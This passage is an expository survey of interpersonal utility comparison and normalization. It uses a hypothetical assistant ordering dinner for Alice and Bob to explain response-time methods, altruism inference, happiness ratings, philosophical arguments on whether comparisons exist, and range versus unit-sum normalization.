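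Now suppose Bob's measured time is 2 seconds and Alice's is 3 seconds for the same two dishes. If they have the same chronometric function, Bob gains more from his favorite than Alice loses, so the assistant should order Bob's favorite. It only has to know whose utility difference is larger, so it doesn't need the exact value of λ. With a third diner, it would also need the shape of c to tell whether one large gain outweighs two small losses.

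But Bob may just decide faster. If his utilities were twice as large, and each unit of difference sped him up half as much, his response times would be the same. Benkert and colleagues prove more generally that choices and times determine the distribution of v only in combination with c, so a conclusion is safe if it holds under every change to c that the analyst can't rule out. The condition for preferring x to y holds under any change that treats the two options alike, even if c differs from person to person. A ranking of Alice's and Bob's gains generally fails this test if each of them can have a different c.

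In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) compare how strongly two groups prefer option x to option y, assuming that both groups have the same chronometric function. For each group, they subtract the proportion of people who choose y within time t from the proportion who choose x within that time. If the result is at least as high for group A as for group B at every t, group A prefers x more strongly on average. When they applied the method to a representative sample of the British population, it contradicted significant results from choice frequencies alone for almost 40% of the questions. They suspect that in several of these cases people had given the answers they thought acceptable. They acknowledge that treating a group's average as its welfare requires comparable units. They also compared younger and older people without correcting for the effect of age on speed, although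 they advise other researchers to correct for such effects.

In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) tried to correct for speed in a study of happiness. They asked about 8,000 people online whether they were "rather happy" or "rather unhappy", among other questions, and gave half of them a middle option too. They then asked people to refine their answers. In all 28 comparisons, people who chose the more extreme description had answered the first question faster on average, and the difference was significant at the 1% level in 25 of them. This is good evidence that stronger feelings make people answer faster, at least within a group.

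To compare groups, Liu and Netzer assume that everyone answers "happy" above the same level of happiness and that people answer faster the further they are from that level. They prove that group A is happier than group B throughout the distribution if, within every time limit, at least as many people in A have answered "happy" and at most as many have answered "unhappy". A weaker condition, which lets one difference make up for the other, is enough to rank the averages. With two possible answers, they could rank the averages in every comparison of groups on job satisfaction, social life and attitudes to risk, but only in some comparisons on overall happiness. With three possible answers, they could not rank the averages in any comparison, because someone in the middle category gets closer to one boundary while moving away from the other.

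If groups differ in speed, fast answers could come from strong feelings or from fast people. Liu and Netzer divided each person's response time by the time the same person took to report their marital status, to remove differences in how fast people read and click. They warn that this won't help if one group pays more attention to a hard question about happiness but not to an easy one about marriage. The division also doesn't reveal the scale of people's feelings. If Bob's feelings were twice as strong but sped up his answers half as much per unit, neither of his response times would change. The correction works only if everyone has the same chronometric function after the division.

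### Sacrifices for other people

Alice may give up a meat-free dish because she knows how much Bob wants his favorite. Suppose she maximizes u_A + w_A·u_B, where both utilities run from 0 to 1. The meat-free dish gives her 1 and Bob 0.5, while Bob's favorite gives her 0 and him 1. If she is indifferent between ordering either dish for both of them, then 1 + 0.5·w_A = w_A, so w_A is 2. Her sacrifices therefore reveal how she trades off his utility against her own.

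But w_A is the product of λ, as Alice sees it, and her altruism α_A, the weight she gives to a gain for Bob compared with an equal gain for herself. She would make the same sacrifices if she thought that dinner mattered twice as much to Bob and cared about both of them equally, or if she thought that it mattered four times as much to him and cared half as much about his gains as about her own.

Bob maximizes u_B + w_B·u_A, so his sacrifices add a second equation, w_B = α_B/λ. If Alice and Bob are equally altruistic and agree about λ, then λ² = w_A/w_B. For example, if w_A is 2 and w_B is 1/8, then λ is 4 and both have an altruism of 1/2. But the same weights also fit λ = 2 if Alice's altruism is 1 and Bob's is 1/4.

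Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply inverse reinforcement learning to people who care about each other. Each person i in a group of n has an intrinsic reward r_i, which covers only what that person wants for themselves, and acts on the combined reward

R_i = r_i + (α_i/(n − 1)) · (the sum of everyone else's intrinsic rewards).

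Someone with α_i = 0 is selfish. In a pair, someone with α_i = 1 values the partner's reward as much as their own, and someone with α_i = −1 wants to harm the partner as much as to benefit themselves. The observer tries to infer both r_i and α_i from everyone's actions.

Intrinsic rewards are generally hard to recover from one group. Even an observer who knows everyone's altruism can recover them only up to a kind of potential shaping, because the partners' habits are part of each person's environment and never change. Moving people between groups changes that environment, so it helps in much the same way as observing one person in two environments, as in the work of Cao and colleagues. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if the observer sees each person in two groups whose behavior differs enough, the data determine every altruism level α_i exactly and every intrinsic reward r_i up to a constant.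 A wrong α_i might fit a person's behavior with one set of partners if the observer adjusted r_i to compensate, but the same adjustment wouldn't fit with different partners. Three people who work in pairs can provide enough groups.

In simulated games with three players at a time, their best method had an altruism error of 0.024 when it saw four different groups and 0.352 when it saw only one. Random guessing scores 1. In a simulated kitchen, they used the inferred rewards to build an AI partner with any chosen level of altruism. Its helpfulness closely matched the chosen level, although every chef in the training data was selfish or slightly hostile. With a rival method, setting the AI to be more altruistic did not help the chef it worked with and sometimes did harm.

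These results separate what people want from how much they care about others, but only because the model already puts everyone's rewards in a common unit. It assumes that everyone has the same choice precision and that people know each other's intrinsic rewards. Suppose Bob's precision is unknown. Doubling his intrinsic reward, doubling his altruism and halving his precision would leave his behavior unchanged. His partners would also behave as before if they gave his rewards half as much weight.

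The model rules out that last change by also assuming that each person is equally altruistic toward everyone. This assumption alone could supply a relative scale. Suppose Carol knows Alice and Bob well, cares about them equally, and would give up twice as much to move Bob from his worst dish to his best as to do the same for Alice. Then λ is 2, according to Carol. But she would behave the same way if she were twice as fond of Bob and thought λ was 1.

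The assistant therefore recovers Carol's opinion of the relative scale, and only if she is impartial. It could compare her opinion with those of other people who know Alice and Bob. If they agreed, that would be some evidence that they were right, especially if Harsanyi was correct that the similarity between people makes such judgments possible. But they might all underestimate how strongly someone feels if that person hides it.

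### Ratings and life satisfaction

An assistant could ask people how satisfied they are. Suppose Alice rates a dinner 8 out of 10 and Bob rates it 6. The usual statistical model assumes that each person has a true level of satisfaction and a set of thresholds, and gives a higher number each time satisfaction passes another threshold. If Bob's satisfaction and all his thresholds were twice as large, he would still say 6. His ratings therefore show where he is on his own scale, and they can be compared with Alice's only if the two have the same thresholds.

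Even shared thresholds aren't enough to compare averages. Suppose people in two groups say they are happy when their happiness is above 0, and 70% of the first group and 60% of the second say so. If happy people in both groups are at 1, but unhappy people are at −10 in the first group and −1 in the second, the first group's average is −2.3 and the second's is 0.2. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that this problem affects almost all findings from happiness surveys. Liu and Netzer explain that a survey with two options can rank the averages only if everyone in one group says they are happy and everyone in the other says they are unhappy. Response times help, because the very unhappy people in the first group should answer especially fast.

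Liu and Netzer cite some evidence about whether people use the scales alike. A 2022 study by Caspar Kaiser compared people's ratings with their memories of how their happiness had changed. Happier people tended to be more reluctant to give high ratings, but the differences in thresholds were usually too small to undermine standard analyses. This supports using ratings to compare large groups, but it is weaker evidence about two individuals. If someone remembers becoming happier but gives the same rating as before, their thresholds have probably moved. But if Bob's thresholds have always been twice as far apart as Alice's, and his feelings twice as strong, we may not be able to tell from his memories.

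The same difficulty affects the assumption about money. In surveys, an extra dollar seems to add less happiness at higher incomes, but Benkert and colleagues note that people might just be reluctant to report very high happiness. Using response times from Liu and Netzer's survey, they could not reject the hypothesis that extra income adds less happiness at higher incomes, and they clearly rejected the opposite. This gives some support to counting a poorer person's dollar for more, but the finding is about averages and doesn't show how much a dollar matters to Alice or Bob.

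Liu and Netzer also prove a result that allows two groups to have different chronometric functions. Suppose that, within every time limit, people in group A answer "happy" at least as often as "unhappy", and people in group B do the reverse. Then A's average happiness is at or above the threshold between the two answers, and B's is at or below it. If both groups have the same threshold, A is at least as happy as B on average, and multiplying either group's distance from the threshold by a positive number wouldn't change that. An assistant that protects the worst-off could use this result, but one that adds up gains and losses would still need a relative scale.

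### Combining goods with gambles

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce argued that most people's utilities have a natural unit after all. Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, considers what happens when someone receives two things together, such as a steak and a can of soup. If x⊕y means receiving both x and y, Luce's formula is

U(x⊕y) = U(x) + U(y) + δ·U(x)·U(y).

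If δ is zero, utilities simply add up. If δ is negative, a second good adds less when the person already has the first, and utility can never exceed −1/δ. If δ is positive, a second good adds more, and the disutility of losses has a limit. When δ isn't zero, Luce chooses units that make it −1 or 1. With δ = −1, for example, two goods worth 0.5 each are worth 0.75 together. Doubling every utility would break the formula, which would give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the pair instead of 1.5. Luce concludes that people whose δ isn't zero have absolute scales, with no free choice of unit, and proposes that two people gain equally when their utilities on these scales are equal.

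The formula requires several assumptions about behavior. The order and grouping of goods must not matter, and every good must have an opposite that cancels it. The utility of a chance at a prize must be the prize's utility times a weight that depends only on the probability of winning. Adding a sure good to a gamble must also be equivalent to adding it to each prize. For example, a coin toss for $20 or nothing, plus a certain $10, must be exactly as good as a coin toss for $30 or $10.

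A choice between two coin tosses shows which type someone is, assuming that receiving two sums is the same as receiving their total. One toss pays $160 or $50 and the other pays $140 or $70, so both average $105. People who prefer the first have δ = 1, people who prefer the second have δ = −1, and people who are indifferent have δ = 0. Luce has no method for comparing people in the last group, whose utilities have no natural limit, but he found few if any such people when he informally polled academic audiences. In *Inherent individual differences in utility* (2011), he wrote that no one had yet shown that the classification holds in the population.

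For someone with δ = −1, the utility of a sum of money x is 1 − e^(−ρx), where a larger ρ means a stronger aversion to risk. A gain of x for one person then counts the same as a gain of y for another if y/x equals the first person's ρ divided by the second's. If Alice's ρ is five times Bob's, $10 to her counts the same as $50 to him. Bob would pay only $30 for his favorite, so the assistant should order a meat-free dish. Luce suggests that richer people have a lower ρ, which would make a poorer person's dollar count for more. But Bob's ρ might be lower only because he is bolder than Alice, and his dollar would still count for a fifth as much as hers.

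Luce's scale also fails the test, because we can double all of Bob's utilities and halve δ without breaking the formula or changing any choice. The unit looks absolute only because Luce sets δ to −1 or 1 for everyone. For two people with δ = −1, this amounts to assuming that their utilities have the same upper limit. Luce also notes that researchers have no established way to estimate that limit.

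| Evidence | What it identifies | What could hide a doubling of Bob's utilities | Assumption that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | A gain divided by the value of a dollar to that person | A dollar is worth twice as much to Bob | A dollar matters equally to everyone, or in a known ratio |
| Response times | Strength of preference, combined with how much it speeds up that person's decisions | Each unit of difference speeds Bob up half as much | Everyone has the same chronometric function, perhaps after a correction for general speed |
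| Sacrifices for others | The weight one person gives to another's utilities | Other people care half as much about each unit of Bob's utility | The person making the sacrifice is impartial and judges other people's gains correctly |
| Ratings | A person's position among their own thresholds | Bob's thresholds are twice as large | Everyone has the same thresholds |
| Goods combined with gambles | Utility as a fraction of its limit | Bob's limit is twice as high | The limit is the same for everyone of the same type |

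## Whether there is a true relative scale to find

None of the evidence considered so far fixes λ without a further assumption. Perhaps λ has a true value that behavior doesn't reveal, or perhaps it has no true value. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy. Evidence underdetermines a claim if it is consistent both with the claim and with a rival that contradicts it. The claim is indeterminate if, in addition, no independent fact makes it or its rival true. The earlier argument that choices can't reveal λ shows only that choices underdetermine λ.

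An example from Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, shows that a quantity can exist even when the available evidence doesn't determine it. Twenty students each write down their city of birth, their favorite author's surname and the species of their first pet. They reveal only which of their three words is longest and which is shortest. These rankings don't determine how many letters the twenty city names have in total, but the total exists because each name has a length, whatever the rankings reveal. Similarly, to conclude that λ doesn't exist because choices don't determine it, we would also have to assume that utility is nothing but a representation of choice. Two values of λ that fit the same choices would then be two descriptions of the same facts, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

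Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, accepts that utilities in this narrow sense are not comparable between people. But someone judging a policy usually wants to know how it affects people's well-being, which depends on what they value and how strongly. Choices are imperfect evidence of what people value, since people also choose things out of habit or because of where a shop displays them. Ng (1997) similarly argues that economists were right to prefer objective concepts such as choice where these are enough, but went too far in abandoning subjective ones.

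People also seem to compare strengths of feeling across different minds when they compare their past and present selves. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, gives the example of someone who enjoys playing the piano more now than as a teenager. The comparison makes sense even though the teenager and the adult have different tastes and personalities, which is some evidence that comparisons don't require a single, fixed set of preferences. However, this may not extend to comparing Alice with Bob, because nobody remembers being both of them in the way the adult remembers being the teenager.

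### Comparisons as value judgments

The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible to feeling as another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every feeling. In 1932, Lionel Robbins added that introspection does not let one person measure another's satisfaction, and he concluded that interpersonal comparisons have no scientific content. Pivato notes that Robbins still thought these comparisons had an important role in economics, as value judgments. On this view, an adviser may recommend Bob's favorite dish, but should present the weight given to Bob's pleasure as a moral opinion, not as a finding.

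The argument from introspection seems to prove too much. Nobody can look into Bob's mind to check that he prefers his favorite to a meat-free dish either, but Robbins did not doubt that people have preferences. A defender of Robbins can reply that Bob's preference predicts what he will order, while λ does not predict anyone's choices. This is a better argument, but it supports Robbins's conclusion only if a claim that no evidence could test has no factual content. Schulz points out that this principle holds on some theories of knowledge but not on others. Even those who accept it could allow that a complete science of the brain might one day provide the evidence.

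### If utility only measures preference

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, considers what follows if utility measures only how high an outcome stands in a person's ranking. Comparing two people's utilities then means comparing how fully the world satisfies each person's preferences. Hausman argues that this is impossible if the utilities have no upper or lower limit, because everyone is infinitely far from both ends. If they do have limits, he argues, the only correct method is the zero-one rule, which assigns 0 to the bottom of each person's ranking and 1 to the top.

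Hausman argues, without appealing to fairness, that if Ira and Jill are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither can be worse off than the other in preference satisfaction, because the world satisfies neither person's preferences at all. Anyone who thinks Jill might still be worse off must have some other quantity in mind, such as suffering.

The rankings in this argument cover everything a person has conceived of, not just the dishes on a menu. Suppose the gap between Alice's best and worst dishes is a thousandth of her full range, and Bob's is three thousandths of his. Then λ is 3. Each person's choices between lotteries over the dishes and the best and worst outcomes they can imagine would reveal these fractions. So if Hausman is right, the premise that was supposed to show that λ has no true value implies that an assistant could in principle learn it.

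But Hausman thinks these comparisons are unacceptable as comparisons of well-being. If Alice came to imagine a new form of bliss that doubled her full range, the menu would cover half as large a share of it, and λ would rise from 3 to 6. Her dinner would count for half as much even though she enjoyed it just as much. Hausman concludes that well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences, since a theory of well-being has to support acceptable comparisons between people.

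*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* denies that the zero-one rule is the only candidate, since one could, for example, equalize the variance of people's utilities instead of their range. Hausman could answer that equal variances usually leave unequal ranges. Going from no satisfaction to complete satisfaction would then count for more in one person than in another, which makes no sense if satisfaction is only a position in a ranking. In a reply to Hausman, Weintraub (1996) also rejects his case for the rule, and adds that Hausman's demand for acceptable comparisons would undermine other plausible theories of the good. If Weintraub is right, those theories have a problem too, but this does not rescue the view that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences.

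### Similar people, similar utilities

If well-being is more than a position in a ranking, choices are only evidence of it, and we need something more to compare it between people. Harsanyi proposed a principle for this in the 1955 article that contains his aggregation theorem. He argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant way we can observe, it is bad scientific method to assume a hidden difference between them, so we should suppose that they get the same utility from similar situations.

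The philosopher Donald Davidson objected that if nothing observable bears on the matter, there is "no scientific reason to postulate anything at all". But an assistant needs a best guess, because it can't suspend judgment as a scientist can. Whichever dish it orders, it acts as if λ were on one side of 2.

A more serious difficulty is that Alice and Bob have different preferences, which is why they disagree about what to order. Harsanyi's answer was that differences in taste have causes, such as biology and upbringing, and that psychological laws connect these causes with tastes. Let V(r, x) be the utility of dish x to anyone shaped by causes r. Bob's utility is then V(r_B, x), where r_B is the causes that shaped him, and Alice's comes from the same function with her own causes. Hausman replies that the laws we can discover connect causes with preferences, not with a common measure of satisfaction.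 Multiplying V by four for everyone shaped by r_B would not change any prediction about what they prefer.

Other defenders of comparison appeal to evolution. Natural selection and common ancestry have given people similar hearts and livers, so they may also have given people similar machinery for wanting things. Schulz finds this argument too weak as it stands. Most leaves on a sugar maple are between 3 and 6 inches across, so even leaves of normal size can differ by a factor of two. If we knew only that λ was between 1.5 and 3, we still couldn't choose Alice and Bob's dinner. Several scales of wanting might also be equally good for survival. And people may learn from their culture how intensely to want things.

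Schulz thinks culture can also support comparisons between people's utilities. Stories and songs teach people what to expect from life and which discomforts to ignore, and this may give members of a culture a similar zero point and unit. Such a scale could spread without being useful. If a myth teaches both a good farming method and a Stoic calm about misfortune, the calm may spread because the farming method works. Schulz concedes that people might learn only how strongly to express their feelings, not how strongly to feel them. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect similar scales within a culture, but little between cultures.

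### A standard that people share

The economist Ken Binmore looks for the relative scale in the standards people use to judge what is fair. His chapter in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark (2008), begins with empathetic preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and another person in another. Suppose Carol imagines an equal chance of becoming Alice or Bob, with that person's tastes. She gives weight U to each unit of Alice's utility and V to each unit of Bob's. A meat-free dish is then worth ½·U + ½·0.5·V to her, and Bob's favorite is worth ½·V. She prefers Bob's favorite if V/U is above 2, so V/U is her own value of λ.

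Dan may have a different value. Binmore cites a 1991 result by Aanund Hylland, which implies that any method of combining such private standards must make one person a dictator if it meets the usual criteria of social choice theory. Harsanyi tried to avoid the problem by imagining people who had forgotten even their empathetic preferences. Since these people would be rational and in identical situations, they would all adopt the same new ones. Binmore objects that ordinary people can't work out what these preferences would be, and have no reason to adopt them in place of their own.

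Binmore's own solution is that social evolution makes people's standards alike. He traces these standards to early agreements about sharing food. A hunter who has plenty shares it, expecting others to do the same when they are lucky. Bargaining over such an agreement is like bargaining without knowing who you will turn out to be, so people need to imagine themselves in each other's place. They use their empathetic preferences to settle what is fair, and the more successful preferences spread. In time, people who share a culture tend to have the same empathetic preferences, and their common value of V/U serves as λ.

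Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, doubts this history. He argues that if early people were selfish and cooperated because they could watch each other closely, as Binmore assumes, a sense of fairness would have given nobody an advantage. But in Binmore's account, a shared sense of fairness helps a group settle on one of the many agreements it can usually sustain, rather than enforce the one it chooses.

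Even if the history is right, one might object that a whole society could agree on a standard that underestimates how much some people suffer. Binmore, who describes himself as a moral relativist, would deny that a shared standard has to match some further moral fact. His position is consistent, but it means λ exists only where people share a standard. If Alice and Bob come from cultures with different standards, an assistant that serves both has two values of λ and no neutral way to choose between them.

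### Beliefs that go beyond the evidence

List accepts Jevons's point that evidence alone does not settle comparisons of utility between people, but denies that this makes them impossible. He compares the problem with translation, following the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist hears a stranger say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and with suitable changes to the rest of the dictionary, either translation fits everything the stranger does. People can still translate because they rely on conventions and prefer simpler schemes.

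List describes two ways to do the same for utility. One is to assume that observable signs, such as facial expressions, have the same connection with utility in everyone. Similar assumptions would also make ratings or response times comparable. The other is to choose two reference states, such as deprivation and plenty, and count the move from one to the other as an equal gain for everyone. Each person's choices between lotteries then determine the rest of their scale. Suppose the gap between Alice's best and worst dishes is worth 1% of that move to her, and Bob's gap is worth 2.5% to him. Then λ is 2.5, and the assistant should order Bob's favorite.

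A different pair of reference states could give a different λ, and this choice matters more than the translation of "Gavagai" because it determines who gets what they want. List replies that he claims only that comparisons are possible and need not be arbitrary. He describes the choice of reference states as normative and leaves open whether there is also a fact about how utilities compare. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* argues that even when the evidence is too weak to settle a comparison, it may leave no doubt that such a fact exists.

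Coakley argues that skeptics ask for too much, since evidence rarely proves a general theory in any science. We only need justified beliefs. Suppose ten students each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string, and seven of them have a longer red piece. If we know nothing else, we should believe that the red pieces are longer in total. We could be wrong, because one student might have cut an enormous piece of blue string, but we have no reason to think so. Coakley relies on two principles: we should treat everyone's information equally unless we have a reason not to (Unbiasedness), and our beliefs about a total must follow our beliefs about its parts (Coherence).

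When we know only how each person ranks the options, these principles lead to a simple score. For each person, we count the options ranked below a given option and subtract the number ranked above it, then add the results across people. A meat-free dish scores 5 with Alice and 0 with Bob, for a total of 5. Bob's favorite scores −5 with Alice and 9 with Bob, for a total of 4, so a meat-free dish wins. But if the kitchen added two meat dishes that Bob ranks between a meat-free dish and his favorite, the favorite would win 6 to 5. Coakley anticipates this problem and says we should use evidence about all the alternatives we can learn about, not just the options at hand.

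A deeper problem with the analogy is that lengths of string have a common unit before anyone measures them, and Jevons doubted that feelings have one. Coakley replies that the overall good might not be a physical quantity. Perhaps minds contain only comparisons between situations, and no absolute amounts of welfare. The true overall good would then be whatever we would be justified in believing it to be if we knew all these comparisons. Nobody could then secretly be what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a utility monster, whose gains outweigh everyone else's.

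This reply allows for a true λ, but only because the rule of equal treatment helps to create it. Coakley defends that rule both as sound scientific method and as equal moral concern for everyone. If the rule depends on the moral defense, Coakley's position is closer to Robbins's than it first appears, because fixing λ then requires a value judgment as well as evidence.

### What a normalization is for

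A normalization such as the zero-one rule can have any of three purposes, which Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord distinguish in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*:

- **An estimate.** The normalization states how people's utilities truly compare. For example, someone might claim that everyone's best outcome really is equally good for them, and everyone's worst equally bad.
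- **A fairness rule.** True comparisons exist, but the normalization overrides them. If Bob were a utility monster, we might reduce his weight so that he didn't win every dispute.
- **A convention.** There is no true comparison, but people need a common scale to reach an equitable agreement. In range voting, for example, every voter scores the candidates within the same fixed limits.

The criticism a normalization is open to depends on whether it is meant as an estimate of a true relative scale, a fairness rule, or a convention. Suppose Bob is starving and Alice has just eaten, and a rule gives the gap between best and worst dish the same value for both. As an estimate, the rule is wrong. As a fairness rule, it might be doing what its designers intended, so a critic would have to argue that equal influence is the wrong goal when someone is starving. As a convention, it can't misstate how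 much more Bob gains, because on this view there is no fact about that, but he may still have good reason to reject the agreement.

Suppose that λ changes when the kitchen adds a dish that nobody would order. The new dish does not change what Alice and Bob gain from the other dishes, so an estimate of those gains should not change. A fairness rule that gave Alice and Bob equal influence over each menu might allow λ to change. A convention could allow it too, unless it led to inconsistent choices or let people gain an advantage by proposing dishes they didn't want.

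Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge normalizations mainly by a principle of equal say, which they apply to moral theories that a person considers equally likely. They think the principle clearly matters for fairness rules and conventions, but disagree among themselves about whether it bears on true comparisons. They also consider the objection that one can't be unfair to a theory, which doesn't apply to Alice and Bob because one can be unfair to people. But if Bob truly gains more from his dinners than Alice does from hers, an AI with an accurate estimate should let him have his way more often, and their unequal influence would not be a defect.

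An objection to the zero-one rule can therefore succeed under one reading of the rule and fail under another. Hausman presents the rule as the only accurate measure of how far people's preferences are satisfied, so he treats its strange results as evidence against equating preference satisfaction with well-being. Karni and Weymark defend a scale from 0 to 1 as a normative judgment. A critic of their view must show both that two people with the same range differ in how much they feel and that this difference ought to affect the decision.

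## Giving everyone the same range or the same total

Range normalization is another name for the zero-one rule, applied here to the options on a menu. It replaces a utility function u with

u*(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u).

Unit-sum normalization instead makes each person's utilities add up to 1. With the worst option again at 0, the formula is

u*(x) = (u(x) − min u) / Σ (u(y) − min u),

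where the sum runs over every option y on the menu. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes neither result, so nobody has to choose a scale or an offset for anyone. A person who is indifferent between all the options gets 0 for each of them.

The two rules agree about Alice and Bob's dinner. Both people's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalization sets λ to 1. Alice's utilities add up to 5, and so do Bob's (5 × 0.5 + 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 5). Unit-sum normalization therefore divides both by 5, and λ is again 1. A meat-free dish has a higher total utility than Bob's favorite under both rules, 1.5 to 1 with range normalization and 0.3 to 0.2 with unit-sum normalization.

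### Why researchers normalize

In their model of people and a robot choosing among arms, Fickinger and colleagues require each person's values for the arms to sum to 1. They give no argument for this requirement, although it affects how much each person counts. Someone who values three arms at 0.51, 0 and 0.49 has a range of 0.51, while someone who values them at 1, 0 and 0 has a range of 1. Here, a good second choice cuts a person's weight by about half. The model also doesn't require the worst arm to be worth 0, so adding a constant to all of a person's values before scaling them changes their weight too. If we add 1 to each of the first person's values and divide by the new total of 4, the preferences are the same but the range falls to about 0.13.

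Normalized utilities are standard in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting and fair division. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the reasons researchers give for normalizing. One is fairness, since every voter has a total of 1 to spread over the candidates, and so has one vote. Another is that nobody can gain by reporting enormous utilities for everything.

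A third reason to normalize, which Aziz describes as somewhat "self-serving", is that theorems about distortion need a limit on utilities. Suppose a voting rule is given only that Alice prefers x to y and Bob prefers y to x. If it picks x, Bob's preference might be any number of times stronger than Alice's, so the loss has no limit. Range normalization makes each preference worth 1, so the two options tie. This makes a theorem possible, but it isn't evidence that Alice and Bob care equally.

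Gölz and colleagues assume only that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1. They note that this is a weaker assumption than those in earlier work, which required each person's utilities to add up to 1 or to span the full range from 0 to 1. Even with normalized utilities, a rule that sees only rankings of m options can have a distortion on the order of √m.

They also describe a 2011 model by Ioannis Caragiannis and Ariel Procaccia in which a unit sum has a natural meaning. Each person votes for one option, choosing each option with a probability equal to its utility for them, so their utilities have to add up to 1. The expected number of votes for an option is then its total utility. In the dinner example, each meat-free dish would get 0.3 votes on average and Bob's favorite 0.2. But Alice and Bob count equally because each casts one vote, regardless of how much dinner matters to them.

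Aziz adds a justification that doesn't require comparing utilities between people. If an outcome achieves a fraction α of the highest possible normalized total, no other outcome can multiply everyone's utility by more than 1/α, because its total would then exceed the highest possible. This remains true if we rescale anyone's utilities. For example, Bob's favorite achieves two thirds of the highest total, so no dish could multiply both people's utilities by more than 1.5. This guarantee doesn't help the assistant choose, because no dish is better than Bob's favorite for both people.

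### An argument from Arrow's conditions

A more principled argument for equal ranges comes from *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999). Economists call the sum of range-normalized utilities relative utilitarianism, and the paper derives it by weakening the conditions in Arrow's theorem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining people's preferences into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions: the ranking is complete and transitive, it respects unanimous preferences, nobody is a dictator, and the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

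The last condition excludes information about strength of preference. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example with three options. One person values them at 1, 0 and α, and another at 0, 1 and α. Arrow's condition requires the same group ranking for every α between 0 and 1, because neither person's order changes. But the third option looks like a good compromise if α is 0.9 and a bad one if α is 0.1.

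Dhillon and Mertens replace this condition with a weaker one, independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as the same lottery over the other options. The group's ranking of the other options must not depend on what people think of a redundant option, as long as it stays redundant. The three ordinary meat dishes on Alice and Bob's menu are redundant, because both people find each of them exactly as good as a coin toss between Bob's favorite and the dish he dislikes.

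This condition favors the range over other measures. A lottery can't be better than the best option in it or worse than the worst, so removing a redundant option never changes anyone's range, though it can change their total. Suppose Alice comes to like the three ordinary meat dishes as much as the meat-free ones. The three are still redundant, since both people now find them as good as a meat-free dish. But Alice's total rises from 5 to 8, so unit-sum normalization raises λ from 1 to 1.6, although nobody has changed their mind about the other seven dishes. Variance normalization, which equalizes how widely utilities are spread, violates the condition for a similar reason.

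Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof that shows what each axiom contributes. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum, scale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and let the weights depend on the whole group's preferences.

- Separability: the rate at which the group trades one person's utility for another's depends only on those two people's preferences. Each person's weight then depends only on their own preferences, so nobody gets extra weight for having unusual tastes.
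- Invariance: the rate doesn't change when people change their minds only about redundant options. If Bob changes his mind about a redundant dish, his weight must stay the same. With enough options, a chain of such changes leads from any of the preferences in the model to any other, so his weight can't depend on his tastes at all.
- Anonymity: the group treats everyone symmetrically, so all the weights are equal.

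This proof needs at least three people. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives relative utilitarianism from related axioms for any number n of people, if there are at least 2n + 4 options. Eight dishes would be enough for Alice and Bob.

The comparison between people comes from anonymity. The rule uses only preferences, so if dinner matters four times as much to Bob as to Alice, the rule cannot account for it. The axioms therefore support equal ranges as a fairness rule or a convention, but not as an estimate of the true λ. Karni and Weymark likewise acknowledge that their argument for the same rule treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

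### Other symmetric rules

In 1970, Amartya Sen objected that giving everyone the same range is not the only symmetric choice. One could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli later raised a similar question about moral theories, asking why we should equalize their maximum and minimum instead of their mean and maximum.

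*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* turns these suggestions into two rules. Mean-min normalization makes the gap between a person's average option and their worst the same for everyone, and max-mean normalization does this for the gap between their best option and their average. Sen's rule matches mean-min normalization if everyone faces the same number of options, because the total it equalizes is the gap between average and worst multiplied by the number of options.

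Both rules treat mirror-image preferences unequally. Suppose one of ten dishes is oysters. Erin hates oysters and likes the other nine dishes equally, so her utilities are 0 for oysters and 1 for each of the others. Frank loves oysters and is indifferent among the other nine, so his utilities are 1 for oysters and 0 for each of the others. Erin's average is 0.9 and Frank's is 0.1.

| Rule | Erin's range | Frank's range | Best choice |
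|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | All ten dishes tie |
| Max-mean | 10 | 1.11 | Anything but oysters |
| Mean-min | 1.11 | 10 | Oysters |

Max-mean normalization gives Erin nine times Frank's weight, and mean-min normalization does the reverse. Frank's utility function is Erin's turned upside down, so it is hard to see why either person should count for more. Giving priority to avoiding very bad outcomes wouldn't justify Erin's extra weight under max-mean normalization, because she gets it for liking nine dishes out of ten, however mild her dislike of oysters may be.

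The rule that Sen offered as equally symmetric therefore has a bias that range normalization lacks, and so do models that assume a unit sum. But his broader point holds, because variance normalization, like range normalization, treats mirror images alike.

### Two classes against rare extremes

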